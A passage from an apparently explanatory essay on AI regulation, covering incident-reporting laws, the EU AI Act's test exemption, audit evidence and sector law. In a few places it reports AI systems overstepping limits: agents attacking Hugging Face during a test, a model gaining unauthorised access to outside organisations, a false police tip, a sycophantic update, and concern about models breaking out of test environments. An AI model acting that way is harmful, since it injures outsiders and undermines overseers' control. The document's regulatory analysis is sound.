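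| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of the most capable models | Incidents linked to catastrophic risk or loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Developers of the most capable models | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours |

The first rule will probably have little effect before December 2027, because the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027.

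None of these rules would require anyone to report the lodger's eviction. The state laws cover catastrophes, and the assistant probably does not count as high-risk. A regulator could therefore learn quickly about one dramatic failure at a large developer and never hear about hundreds of wrong notice periods. It would need complaints from the public or samples of ordinary conversations to find those errors.

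The time limits generally run from when the company learns of the incident, so they don't help if nobody is looking for incidents. A limit of 15 days from discovery would not have made Anthropic discover Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police any sooner.

### Does the AI Act cover tests before release?

The AI Office's first large case may show how far its powers reach. It concerns incidents in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies.

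OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Its first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

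*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, so it has not found that either company broke the law.

The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into use. Both attacks happened during tests, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such attacks. If the exclusion does apply, it would leave a large gap in the Act, because a test can harm outsiders whether or not the developer ever sells the model.

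Pistillo distinguishes between whether the Act covers a model that its developer only uses internally and what the developer of a covered model must do before releasing it. For covered models, Article 55 and the Code require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks during development too. The AI Office could therefore accept that the Act doesn't regulate an experiment and still ask whether the developer had properly assessed a model that it later sold.

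This seems the most convincing route to enforcement, but the AI Office would have to prove that the risk assessment was inadequate, and an accident alone does not prove that. The argument also works poorly for a model that never reaches the market.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act can cover those models too. Under its interpretation, a company puts a system into use when it gives its own staff in the EU access to it, and only systems built and used purely for scientific research are exempt. The paper accepts that the question is open. The answer could matter for months at a time, since OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. California avoided this uncertainty by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

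A company would also find it harder to rely on the exemption in Article 2(8) if it was testing a model it had already released. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, nine months before the model sent the false police tip. A similar event in Europe might fall outside the exemption even if it happened during a test.

### Do these measures reduce harm?

Most of the evidence covers whether organisations adopt a measure, which is much easier to assess than whether the measure prevents harm. For example, the number of EU training summaries rose once fines were possible, but this doesn't show that any author, patient or tenant is better off.

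Adoption can be low when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for the bias audits required by New York City's hiring law and found 18 audits. The law covers only tools that substantially help or replace human decisions, and employers judge whether theirs do, so outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer is breaking the law.

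Some of the best evidence that audits can improve a system comes from face-analysis software, an older technology than generative AI. A 2018 audit found that software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of other people. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

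The contrast suggests that publicly naming companies made a difference, but the study covered only five. The three audited companies also knew which test to improve on. Fewer errors on a test may mean less harm to the public, though the study did not measure that. A similar study of generative models would also have to handle varying answers and models that change between audits.

Most evidence on monitoring after release comes from companies' own accounts, such as OpenAI's report on its sycophantic update. Quick detection presumably spared some users, but nobody has measured how many. The EU's monitoring duty for high-risk systems has not started, so there are no results to study.

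Incident reports are a poor measure of success because a reporting rule changes the number of reports. Suppose a type of system causes 1,000 harmful errors a year and people report 5% of them. If a new rule halves the errors and raises the reporting rate to 20%, the numbers become:

Before: 1,000 × 5% = 50 reports

After: 500 × 20% = 100 reports

Reports double although harm has halved. To know that the rule had worked, a regulator would need an independent estimate of the errors, for example from a random sample of conversations.

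Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied what organisations and others do after an incident. They took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to extract the reported responses. They could classify 6,893 of the entries. An existing list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover many of the responses, so they added four categories:

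- correcting or restricting a system
- legal and regulatory action
- financial measures
- avoidance and denial

These additions account for 36.9% to 41.9% of the labels, depending on the database, and at least three-quarters of the classified entries include one. Plans made before an incident may therefore leave out much of what happens afterwards, such as lawsuits and denials. The denial category is useful because a company that denies a fault can keep regulators waiting for the information they need to stop it.

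Popchanovska and colleagues do not claim that any response worked. A "response" in their data may be only a promise or advice to users, and they did not check whether anyone carried it out. News outlets also cover public disputes more than quiet repairs, so the study may overstate the share of legal actions and understate the share of technical fixes. Someone could use the data to choose cases for follow-up, then check whether the same failure happened again.

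### Where measures conflict or miss the problem

The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to the model, so the model's documentation could stay accurate even after another part of the system changes, such as when Claude Fable 5 got a new safety filter. Rules that require a new check when a system's behaviour changes would cover these cases better.

Tests of a model also miss much of the harm from malicious use, the most common failure mode among the incidents Li and colleagues studied. Measures against misuse have to address both safeguards and people's conduct.

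The EU took this approach when it banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if their providers lack reasonable safeguards. Deliberately using a system to make such material also breaks the law.

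A general image generator can stay on the market if its safeguards are good enough, because the ban does not forbid the technical ability to generate images. The ban will probably be hardest to enforce against downloaded models, whose developers can't control what users do. Still, it protects third parties more directly than a training summary or an accuracy test.

Privacy can conflict with testing for bias. An employer can't compare selection rates by ethnicity if it doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity, and EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. Regulation 2026/1744 now lets developers and deployers use it to find and correct bias when no other data will do. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it when they have finished.

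These conditions are sensible, but they could make it hard for an independent auditor to repeat the test. The employer could keep the data, run the auditor's software on its own computers, and share only the totals. Logs raise a similar problem, because the best record of what a chatbot told someone is also a record of a private conversation. A deployer could limit who may read its logs and delete them after a fixed period that gives people enough time to complain.

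Openness can also weaken security. OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason not to publish how they contain agents during tests, since the details might help an attacker. They have much less reason to withhold those details from the AI Office, which can examine them in confidence. The public would then depend on the AI Office to judge the details well.

### Is existing sector law enough?

Some people would rather rely on the laws that already govern each field. Discrimination law applies to a biased hiring tool, consumer law to a misleading chatbot, and medical device law to software that diagnoses patients. Regulators in these fields know what a good result looks like, which a general AI regulator often doesn't. Separate AI rules can also make a company prove the same thing twice.

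The EU has partly accepted this argument. Regulation 2026/1744 moves AI in machinery under the machinery law, but the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. The regulation also lets the Commission limit AI Act duties for other regulated products where existing law gives at least equal protection.

Older laws can also apply directly to generative AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, concerning its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the network. This is evidence that regulators did not need the AI Act to begin, but they started investigating only after the images had appeared. Legislators then decided they also needed a specific ban.

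The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls existing law "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI. It explains that people often can't find out why a system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly. This is a stronger reason to require records and disclosure than to write a new definition of unfairness, because discrimination law already has one.

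Sector law is probably enough to establish that a tenant must get the right notice period and that a landlord can't blame its chatbot for a wrong one. It is poorly suited to failures that begin with the model's developer. A housing regulator has no obvious power to make a developer announce an update, disclose its training data or secure a test environment, and each sector's regulator would have to ask the same few developers separately. General AI rules add most by giving one authority the power to get that information and share it with sector regulators.
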